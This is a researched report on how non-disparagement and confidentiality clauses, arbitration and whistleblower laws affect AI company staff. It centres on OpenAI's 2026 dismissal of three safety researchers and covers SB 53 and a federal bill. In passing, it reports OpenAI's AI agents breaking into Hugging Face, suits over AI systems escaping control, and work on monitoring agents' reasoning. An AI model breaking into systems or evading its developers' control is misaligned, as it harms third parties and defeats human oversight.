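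The order did not stop the book. Flatiron Books, the publisher, said that the order had no effect on its parent company, Macmillan, and did not mention the claims in the book, and that it would keep promoting the memoir. Meta nevertheless told the press that the ruling confirmed the book was "false and defamatory" and should never have come out, although the arbitrator had not needed to decide whether the book was true.

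More than a year later, the order still restricted what Wynn-Williams could say. At the 2026 Hay Festival, a British literary event, she sat on stage in silence while other people discussed her book. The organisers took copies off sale in case selling them counted as promotion by her, according to TechRadar's *She sat in silence as others discussed her "hostage situation"* (2026). At the reported maximum of $50,000 per breach, sixteen breaches would cost her more than the payout. Meta maintains that the order is binding and that the company is entitled to ask her to obey it.

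On 25 June 2026, Sarah Wynn-Williams sued Meta in a federal court in California. She asked the court to halt the arbitration, which she called retaliatory, and to overturn the interim order, according to Selendy Gay's *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026). The judge heard arguments in August and ruled against her on 4 September. *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judge found she had given up her right to challenge the order in court by taking part in the arbitration for more than a year. The ruling was based on her delay, not on whether the clause was lawful.

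A signer who ignores an arbitration risks losing it by default, but one who mounts a defense may waive their objections. A former employee would therefore need legal advice as soon as the dispute starts, possibly within days of a book or article appearing.

Meta's case against Wynn-Williams weakens one reassurance that OpenAI's former staff gave each other. Barnes thought it would be totally against OpenAI's interests to sue someone over reasonable safety criticism, and Hilton made a similar point about the company's image. But Meta was willing to accept bad publicity to enforce its clause eight years after Wynn-Williams left. Her memoir made personal allegations about named executives, though, and an AI company might be more reluctant to act against a sober critique of its safety tests.

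The case is limited evidence of a chilling effect, however. The clause did not deter Wynn-Williams, who wrote the book anyway and took her allegations to the SEC, the Justice Department and Congress. The arbitrator's order silenced her. The people the clause did deter never published anything, so Meta had nothing to take to arbitration. Her treatment may now discourage people at other companies, but nobody can tell how many from a single case.

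### What changed when states narrowed NDAs

Economists can get around part of this problem by checking whether workers become more critical after their state stops employers from enforcing some of these contracts. Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr did this in *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), using reviews from Glassdoor, where people rate their employers anonymously.

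One study examined laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois that took effect between January 2019 and January 2020. The laws limited employers' power to use contracts to hide unlawful conduct at work. New Jersey's was the narrowest and covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment. The study uses "NDA" to include non-disparagement agreements, because employers often combine the two, so its results cannot show which silences people more.

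Simply comparing employers with and without NDAs would not have shown how far NDAs silence people. Industries that use more NDAs have higher average Glassdoor ratings, but that could be because NDAs hide complaints or because firms with valuable secrets also treat their staff better. Comparing California before and after its law would not have been enough either, because the state introduced other anti-harassment measures at about the same time.

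The researchers therefore combined three comparisons, a method called triple differences. They looked at how reviews changed after a law took effect, whether the change was larger in industries where more workers had NDAs, and whether that gap also appeared in states without such a law. A new harassment law that affected every industry in a state equally would not affect the estimate. The 2022 draft of the study by Sockin, Sojourner and Starr based its main estimate on about 3.7 million reviews written between January 2015 and June 2021. It took the share of workers with NDAs in each of 15 industries from a survey of 33,000 people on the pay website Payscale. The share ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services.

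In the draft, the main estimate was a fall in ratings of 0.27 stars out of five for an industry where every worker had an NDA, compared with one where nobody did. About 60% of workers in an average industry had one, so the fall there was 0.6 × 0.27, or roughly 0.16 stars, which is 4.7% of the average rating of 3.48. The fall is slightly larger in the published version, at about 6%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026).

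| What changed after the laws | Estimated effect | Version of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Average employer rating | Down about 6% | Published, 2026 |
| Reviews mentioning harassment | Up 24% | Published, 2026 |
| Length of the "Cons" section | Up about 8% | Published, 2026 |
| Length of the "Pros" section | No change | Published, 2026 |
| One-star reviews | Up 16% | Draft, 2022 |
| Reviewers hiding details such as their job title | Down 20% | Draft, 2022 |

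Complaints grew longer while praise did not change, as one would expect if the contracts had been suppressing bad news in particular. The fall in concealment also supports this, since people who expect retaliation have more reason to hide who they are. Some of the percentage changes are small in absolute terms. In the draft, only 1.9% of reviews mentioned harassment to begin with, so the estimated 22% rise amounted to about four more such reviews per thousand.

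It seems unlikely that ratings fell because workplaces got worse, since employers who can no longer hide misconduct have more reason to prevent it. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited NDAs. The paper is an early draft, but if its findings hold up, workers complained more while their conditions were improving, which suggests they were freer to speak.

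Sockin and his co-authors attributed 20% to 30% of the changes in ratings and concealment to press coverage of NDAs around the time the laws passed. The scandal over the film producer Harvey Weinstein had a similar but temporary effect more than a year earlier, with no change in the law. Press coverage may also have had this effect at OpenAI, where former staff learned from Piper's reports that many others had the same secret agreement and disliked it. Studies that measure leaks through the press are harder to interpret because journalists may also have tried harder to get information from employees once such laws passed, as Hostead, Huang and Pinto (2025) noted in *Employee Non Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*.

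The Glassdoor study is the best evidence here that these contracts suppress criticism on a large scale, but it is an imperfect guide to AI companies. Its reviewers were anonymous, which already gave them some protection, so the effect could be larger for people who criticise an employer by name. The effect could also be smaller, because the laws freed people to discuss unlawful treatment at work, which is often a personal grievance. A researcher who thinks a lawful product launch was reckless may have less urge to speak. The study measures averages across millions of reviews, so it cannot show whether a contract kept any particular safety problem secret.

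### Obeying terms that courts would not enforce

Barnes later learned from lawyers that OpenAI's agreement was probably unenforceable, which would have helped her only if she had known it when deciding what to say. The closest research is on non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a competitor and which some states refuse to enforce. Starr, Prescott and Bishara surveyed about 11,500 American workers for *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020). Workers with non-competes were less likely to move to a competitor even in states where courts would not enforce the agreements, and they often gave the agreement as a reason for turning down an offer.

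In later work, Prescott and Starr found that employees tend to believe their non-competes are enforceable even when they are not, and that correcting this belief changed what they said they would do. People who sign non-competes may differ from those who do not, and changing jobs is not the same as criticising a former employer. But the mistake is easy to make with any contract, because most employees don't know whether a court would enforce what they signed.

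People can also read a clause too narrowly. Barnes assumed that OpenAI's clause was narrower than its wording, so she felt freer to speak than a literal reader would have. People's beliefs about a clause can therefore affect how freely they speak more than its text or the law does.

Sockin and his co-authors give the example of Pariss Athena, who described on a podcast the racism she had experienced while working at a large technology company. Almost as soon as the episode came out, she asked the host to take it down. She had forgotten that she was under an NDA and now feared legal consequences. Their account does not mention any threat from the company.

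If fear alone doesn't keep people silent, a letter from the company may. An employment lawyer quoted in the draft advises companies to have all staff sign NDAs when they are hired. If someone later posts a bad review, he says, a "strong letter" enclosing the agreement may persuade them to remove it. Such letters rarely become public, so counting lawsuits understates how often companies use these contracts. More than 100 employers have sued Glassdoor to identify reviewers, though most failed.

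The Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026), at Stanford, studied a California law against secret settlements and reported that forced silence had left harassment survivors who settled isolated, struggling to find jobs and afraid of enforcement. Their situation differs from that of an AI researcher with a technical concern, but their fear comes from a similar promise of silence. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), a law review note, argues that confidentiality agreements cause wider harm even when employers don't enforce them, and that they can restrict employees' freedom as much as non-competes do. If so, an AI company that withdraws only its non-disparagement clause may leave the greater deterrent to speaking, its confidentiality terms, in place.

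### Asking people inside AI companies

A survey could in principle separate the causes of silence that outsiders confuse. It could ask former staff whether they had ever withheld a criticism and, if so, whether the main reason was a non-disparagement clause, a confidentiality agreement or concern for their career. The answers would be much more useful from a random sample than from volunteers, such as the people who answered the AI Whistleblower Initiative's anonymous survey.

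Even a well-designed survey would struggle to reach the people most afraid to speak. Someone under a secrecy term may think that answering truthfully would itself be a breach, and someone who trusts neither the promise of anonymity nor their former employer will not reply. The results would therefore understate how effectively the clauses silence people.

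## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. A week later, all three publicly criticised the company. OpenAI disputed their account but is not reported to have invoked a ban on criticism. It had dismissed them under its confidentiality rules, which it kept when it dropped its non-disparagement clauses in 2024. The researchers say they never disclosed company secrets and that the accusation was a pretext.

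### The leak investigation

Many AI models write out their intermediate reasoning as text, called a chain of thought, which people can check for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argued that the industry should preserve people's ability to do this. Korbak and Balesni wrote the paper before they joined OpenAI, with co-authors who included Wang and senior people at the company.

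By the summer of 2026, some AI company staff were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research non-profit, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one.

On 1 September the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", but within weeks the company was looking for the source. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff questioned several employees and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some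 of the three had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

OpenAI had reasons to take leaks seriously. Its model designs are among its most valuable secrets, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* noted that the dismissals came weeks after the arrest of a man accused of bugging its meeting rooms. But the three researchers and Greenblatt all deny being The Information's source, and OpenAI has not accused any of them of this in its public statements.

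### What each side says

OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", Common Dreams reported. It later said that they had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, KJZZ reported. It has not said publicly what the information was or which policy each of them broke.

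| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's reply | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator | Talking to METR was his job | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets first | The same |
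| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, and she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | It had no problem with the access itself |

The public record establishes little beyond the dismissals, OpenAI's general reason for them, and Korbak's assignment to work with METR. The specific reasons in the table come from the researchers, who say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

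The researchers deny ever giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, but this does not fully answer OpenAI's charge. Someone can break a rule about approved channels without revealing a secret, for instance by discussing harmless material on a private phone. If that is all that happened, both sides could be telling the truth, although dismissal would look harsh. OpenAI's statements suggest that it found something more serious, but outsiders cannot check.

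Disappearing messages make this harder to resolve. An investigator could reasonably worry about a conversation with an outsider that nobody can read afterwards. But Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that using them is a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley, and this is also reasonable, since a stolen phone then reveals less. Their use is therefore weak evidence of a leak, and it also left the researchers without messages that might have cleared them.

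Korbak believes the charge was a pretext and that OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. The timing and the lack of written reasons give him some grounds for suspicion. But Pachocki had publicly worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor, so the researchers' concern was hardly forbidden at OpenAI. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quoted Balesni as saying that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". That explanation would fit the known facts at least as well as a plan to silence critics.

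Whichever explanation is right, the case shows how much power confidentiality rules give an employer over current staff. A company normally has to bring a claim and prove a breach to enforce a non-disparagement clause against a former employee. OpenAI could dismiss the researchers based on its own investigation, without first proving anything to a judge or arbitrator. Whether California law would protect staff in their position is a separate question. The rules also make it risky for a dismissed employee to publicly dispute the dismissal, because publishing the disputed material to show it was harmless could be another breach.

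### Talking to outside evaluators

Korbak's work with METR began after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI allowed METR to conduct a limited inquiry and made Korbak the main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the agents' logs. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal.

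Greenblatt was therefore both helping with an inquiry OpenAI had approved and campaigning against opaque model designs, the subject of his exchange with Balesni. Permission to discuss the logs with him would not automatically cover the designs, but the two subjects are hard to separate in practice. A researcher explaining why a log shows so little of an agent's reasoning may have to describe how the model reasons, which could reveal part of its design.

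Employees need to know whom they may talk to, what they may say and which channels they may use. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about the proposal, and that the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details. Even if both claims are true, he may still have used the wrong channel.

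It is also unclear whose permission counted. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. The researchers say they communicated with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (top executives). Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* also quoted their claim that they acted "within the working norms of the time".

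That phrase suggests the researchers relied partly on custom, whereas OpenAI says its policies were clear. An executive might approve a conversation that the security team later treats as a violation, especially if the approval was informal. A short written approval naming the recipient, material and channel would have prevented much of this dispute.

In October, Anthropic announced that it would give staff of the evaluator METR "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems. It told its employees to share information with METR except in listed categories, including model architectures, which it thought too likely to leak. This rule is easier to follow than a general duty not to mishandle sensitive information. But the exception for architectures covers the subject that most worried OpenAI's three researchers, since a model's architecture can determine whether anyone can monitor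 its reasoning.

OpenAI relied more on physical controls in a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, in which one employee from METR and one from Redwood tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the two had access to the company's internal code and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company had the right to redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

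These precautions address a real risk, because people move between evaluators and AI companies, as Balesni did when he left Apollo Research for OpenAI, and they can take what they know with them. But an evaluator who sees only approved documents may miss a problem that the company has not recognised or would prefer to hide. Employees can point out such problems only if they feel safe talking.

Korbak said the three had heard from former colleagues who were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would be too frightened to tell auditors "what's really going on". These accounts come from people in a dispute with OpenAI, and nobody has measured the effect. It would not be surprising, because an employee who is unsure of the rules could lose their job by telling an evaluator too much but risks nothing by staying silent. OpenAI did not publicly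 explain what the person it had chosen to talk to METR had done wrong, so colleagues could not learn from his dismissal what to avoid.

### The letter and OpenAI's answer

On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies. They asked the company to keep its commitment to bring in outside assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and let its researchers continue to talk openly with the wider safety field. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from working with METR.

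OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduced their statement, in which they agreed that preserving monitorability required a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. They also said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors. Before the letter became public, staff had received an internal memo stating that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. Outsiders can infer little from this agreement about why the researchers were dismissed, because a company can support outside evaluation and still punish someone unfairly for how they took part in it.

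OpenAI kept the most concrete part of its promise on 16 November, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The fear that OpenAI would abandon METR had not come true.

However, this access was narrower than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators on 12 September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

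Apollo's terms also require its assessors to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no industry standard exists yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

This rule is clearer than whatever rules governed Korbak's conversations, and it should protect approved employees from later being accused of speaking to the wrong person. It is much less useful to an employee who wants to warn an assessor without managers finding out. That employee could still report anonymously through OpenAI's own channel or go to a government agency, but the people who received the report might not have the assessors' technical knowledge.

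### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Early reports did not say what they had allegedly disclosed.

OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner for the leak. He said he was dismissed because of his security memo to the board, and that the document he had shared with three outside researchers was harmless brainstorming.

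In both years, OpenAI accused people of mishandling information soon after they had raised concerns, and the accused replied that their contact with outside researchers had been harmless. This somewhat supports Wang's claim that the three were not the first people pushed out "under suspicious circumstances", but it is not strong evidence of a policy of retaliation. Safety researchers have more reason than most employees to share ideas with outsiders, so a company that strictly enforced its information rules would catch them more often even if it did not want to silence them.

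Based on what is publicly known, Korbak's dismissal is harder for OpenAI to defend than Aschenbrenner's. Aschenbrenner chose to send out a document, whereas OpenAI had assigned Korbak to talk to the organisation in question. OpenAI would need to show that Korbak went beyond that assignment.

### Exit terms and questions from Congress

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI offered exit agreements to the three researchers. In 2024 the company promised to drop the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers, and in August a spokeswoman said it had "voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees", according to The Washington Post's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). If OpenAI kept its word, the three could have signed a standard agreement and still criticised the company, so their public statements do not show whether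 they signed anything. A release of claims could still have stopped them from suing over their dismissal.

Press reports of the dismissals mention no lawsuit by the three researchers. California sued OpenAI in November, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* described that case as concerning about 80 incidents in which the company allegedly lost control of its AI systems.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the dismissal of what they called "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested answers by 13 November.

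The lawmakers asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Right to Warn similarly demands no retaliation. OpenAI already says that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, and that it dismissed these three for how they handled information. The promise would therefore add little unless it also covered how people raise concerns. The letter was a request, not a subpoena, so OpenAI was not legally required to answer.

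## Laws that void silencing clauses for AI staff

House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers, but a company can withdraw a promise. A statute can make silencing terms unlawful whether or not the company agrees. California passed such a statute, SB 53, for some AI staff in September 2025, four months after a broader bill was introduced in Congress. Both measures protect people who report to managers or public officials, but neither mentions the press.

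### What SB 53 bans in contracts

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main whistleblower rules are in section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text on FindLaw, a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting certain dangers to certain people. It also may not retaliate against an employee who reports them.

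A company can therefore break the law just by having an employee sign a prohibited agreement, as it can under the SEC's Rule 21F-17. The ban applies to the confidentiality agreement a researcher signs when joining and to the company's policy on leaks. It would also apply to a non-disparagement clause that made no exception for complaints to the attorney general.

SB 53 is weaker than the SEC's Rule 21F-17 in one respect, because it forbids contracts that "prevent" a disclosure, whereas the SEC rule forbids any action to "impede" one. A company could argue that a confusing clause discourages people from reporting without preventing them. A clear exception for such disclosures should satisfy both laws and leave the rest of the clause in force. SB 53 does not stop an AI company from making its staff promise never to criticise it in a newspaper.

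Section 1107.1 also bars frontier developers from using contracts that block disclosures under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. Section 1102.5 already banned rules and policies that block these disclosures, but it did not mention contracts.

### Who can report, and about which dangers

A covered employee is someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if it causes injury or property loss, and loss of control over a model if it kills or injures someone. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a broad reading would include anyone responsible for information security, while a narrow one might include only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. A court may have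 to decide which reading applies.

A product manager who knows that the company skipped a test could fall outside the definition. Most contractors also fall outside it, although AI companies often use them to test models for weaknesses. An earlier version of the bill protected contractors, but a California Assembly committee analysis lists their removal among the late changes. The definition does not mention former employees, so they cannot be sure of protection.

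The danger must also be extreme. *Catastrophic risk*, as Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) gives the definition, means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
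- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

A chatbot that encouraged hundreds of users to harm themselves on different days would probably not qualify under SB 53, because the deaths would not come from one incident. A cyberattack that a human directs does not qualify under the second heading, however much damage it does. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face in July 2026. An autonomous cyberattack is the kind of danger SB 53 covers, but the employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that this one could cause $1 billion in damage or seriously hurt more than 50 people.

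Employees who cannot meet these tests can still report violations of SB 53 under the general whistleblower law. SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also forbids them to make materially misleading statements about those risks. Breaking these rules is illegal, so any employee can report a violation without estimating casualties.

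This helps in the case Jacob Hilton described in 2024, in which commercial pressure leaves a team too little time to follow OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Skipping a required step would then have broken only a voluntary commitment, but it may now break the law if the step is part of the framework OpenAI published under SB 53.

### Where a report can go

A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The attorney general also runs a whistleblower hotline.

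However, an employee's report may achieve little, even if the employee follows the statute exactly. As LawAI points out, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

Large frontier developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give anyone who files a report a monthly update on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report. For catastrophic risks, the law requires more than OpenAI promises in its own policy. It also partly meets the Right to Warn signers' demand for an anonymous route to the board, but not their demand for one to an independent organisation.

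People may use the channel if they believe in good faith that a danger exists, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" it. Someone who makes an honest but poorly supported report may therefore have no claim under section 1107.1 if their identity leaks and the company punishes them.

### Remedies, and the researchers OpenAI dismissed

An employee who sues must show that a protected report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay their legal fees.

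The employee can also ask a judge for a temporary order before the case is decided, and needs only to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. A temporary order could matter more than eventual damages to someone whose work visa or unvested equity depends on staying employed.

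The state Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. Both amounts are small for a company with revenue in the billions, so the main deterrent is the employee's lawsuit.

These rules could matter if the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 went to court. Given their work, they appear to have been covered employees. Warnings they gave to their managers might count as protected reports, but their conversations with METR and Ryan Greenblatt would not, because outside evaluators are not among the permitted recipients.

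If Tomek Korbak could show that he warned someone with authority over him about monitoring and that the warning contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway for how he handled information. To do that, it would need to produce evidence it has so far kept private. Korbak's harder task would be to connect a general loss of oversight to a specific danger on the scale the statute requires.

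### What the federal bill would protect

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in Congress on 15 May 2025, with three Democrats and two other Republicans as its first co-sponsors. The bill would protect reports about AI security vulnerabilities and AI violations.

An "AI security vulnerability" is a security failure that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or other means, such as storing a leading model's weights on a badly protected server. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about poor security at OpenAI seems to have described this kind of problem. But he sent it to directors, and the bill protects internal reports only if they go to a supervisor or to someone "working for the employer" who has the authority to act. A court might have to decide whether an outside director fits that description.

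An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum number of casualties and does not require the harm to occur in particular ways. It could therefore cover a chatbot that encourages users to harm themselves, even if the company has broken no law.

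The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a vulnerability or violation, even if they turn out to be wrong. They could report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or a manager.

The paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase about failing to respond makes whistleblowers show both that a danger existed and that the company dealt with it badly. An employer could then cite any response, however superficial, as a defence. This may overstate the burden, since a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate would be enough. But the phrase creates a worse problem for the first person to notice a danger. If they tell a manager at once, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so it is unclear whether they have reported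 a failure.

### How the bill treats contracts and compensation

Under the bill, no contract, policy or condition of employment can waive or alter the rights and remedies it creates. A researcher who reported a danger to a regulator would therefore keep the bill's protection even if a confidentiality agreement forbade the report. The bill does not ban confidentiality agreements or non-disparagement clauses themselves.

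Voiding these clauses would help people who already know their rights. But as Gitau and colleagues point out, it would do little for someone who reads a broad clause, believes it and so never reports anything. They want Congress to copy Rule 21F-17 and make it unlawful to impose or maintain a clause that people could reasonably understand as a ban on protected reports. California's SB 53 goes some way towards this by forbidding frontier developers to enter into such contracts. The federal bill would protect more people than SB 53 but do less about the wording of their contracts.

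The bill would also stop companies from forcing protected whistleblowers into arbitration first, as OpenAI's 2024 release could have done. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not reached a final decision within 180 days, they could sue in federal court and get a jury trial.

Under the bill, a successful whistleblower would get their job back with the same seniority, twice the back pay owed with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Equity may be worth as much as salary at these companies. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. They think the bill would probably cover lost equity, but warn that courts disagree about unvested grants, and they want Congress to name equity in the text.

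The bill's ban on discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" may matter more to former staff. A company that excluded a former employee from a tender offer because they had gone to a regulator might break this rule, even if it left their vested shares intact.

### Why Congress has not passed it

The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, chaired by Bill Cassidy. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's press release *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley welcomed a letter from 22 groups urging Cassidy to support the bill. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation.

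Legal 500 reports that Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent in late September. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill quickly, but a single senator can stop it by objecting. The bill was still pending on 5 November, so the attempt had failed. Legal 500 does not name an objector or give a reason for the failure.

The failure is weak evidence of how much opposition the bill faces. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes how, in the last week before the election campaign, senators from both parties blocked each other's requests for unanimous consent on subjects from children's online safety to federal spending. A senator may also object to get a hearing or an amendment rather than to defeat the bill.

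If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The amendment to the defence bill would be a quicker way to enact the protections, but limits on exporting AI chips to China dominated the negotiations over that bill in November.

Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill has had support from both parties, so the change won't necessarily hurt it. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and has just won a House seat, wants federal protection for AI whistleblowers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But a Republican president would still have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto.

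### European protection for reports about the AI Act

A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the directive has also covered breaches of that Act since 2 August 2026. Employees rely on the national laws that implement the directive, so procedures and penalties differ between countries.

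The directive protects current and former workers, job applicants, contractors and shareholders who learn of a breach through their work. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation because of the report. LawAI observes that SB 53 does not protect relatives, although both partners in a Bay Area couple often work in AI.

Under Article 24 of the directive, people cannot waive these rights in any agreement, including an arbitration agreement made before a dispute begins. Under Article 21, people are not liable for breaking a restriction on disclosure if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. A company therefore could not use a confidentiality or non-disparagement clause to punish a report that met the directive's conditions. EU countries must also penalise anyone who hinders reporting, which could include a company that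 uses a contract to do so.

Unlike SB 53 and the federal bill, the directive can protect people who go public. They normally have to report to the authorities first and wait up to three months, or six in some cases, for appropriate action. They can go public sooner if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or have little effect.

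The directive still covers only reports of a breach, which it defines to include conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules without technically violating them. An employee might therefore use it to report a company that exploited a loophole in the AI Act. It would not cover a danger that the Act allows companies to create. For example, the Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so an employee who objected to such a system could not report it as a breach of the Act.

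### New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also set safety rules for frontier developers. The RAISE Act does not appear to contain whistleblower protections of its own, but staff in both states can use general whistleblower laws that cover more kinds of danger than California's.

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects current and former employees, and some independent contractors, who report a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, though they usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. A serious risk to even one person can qualify, according to LawAI, whereas SB 53 normally requires a risk to more than 50.

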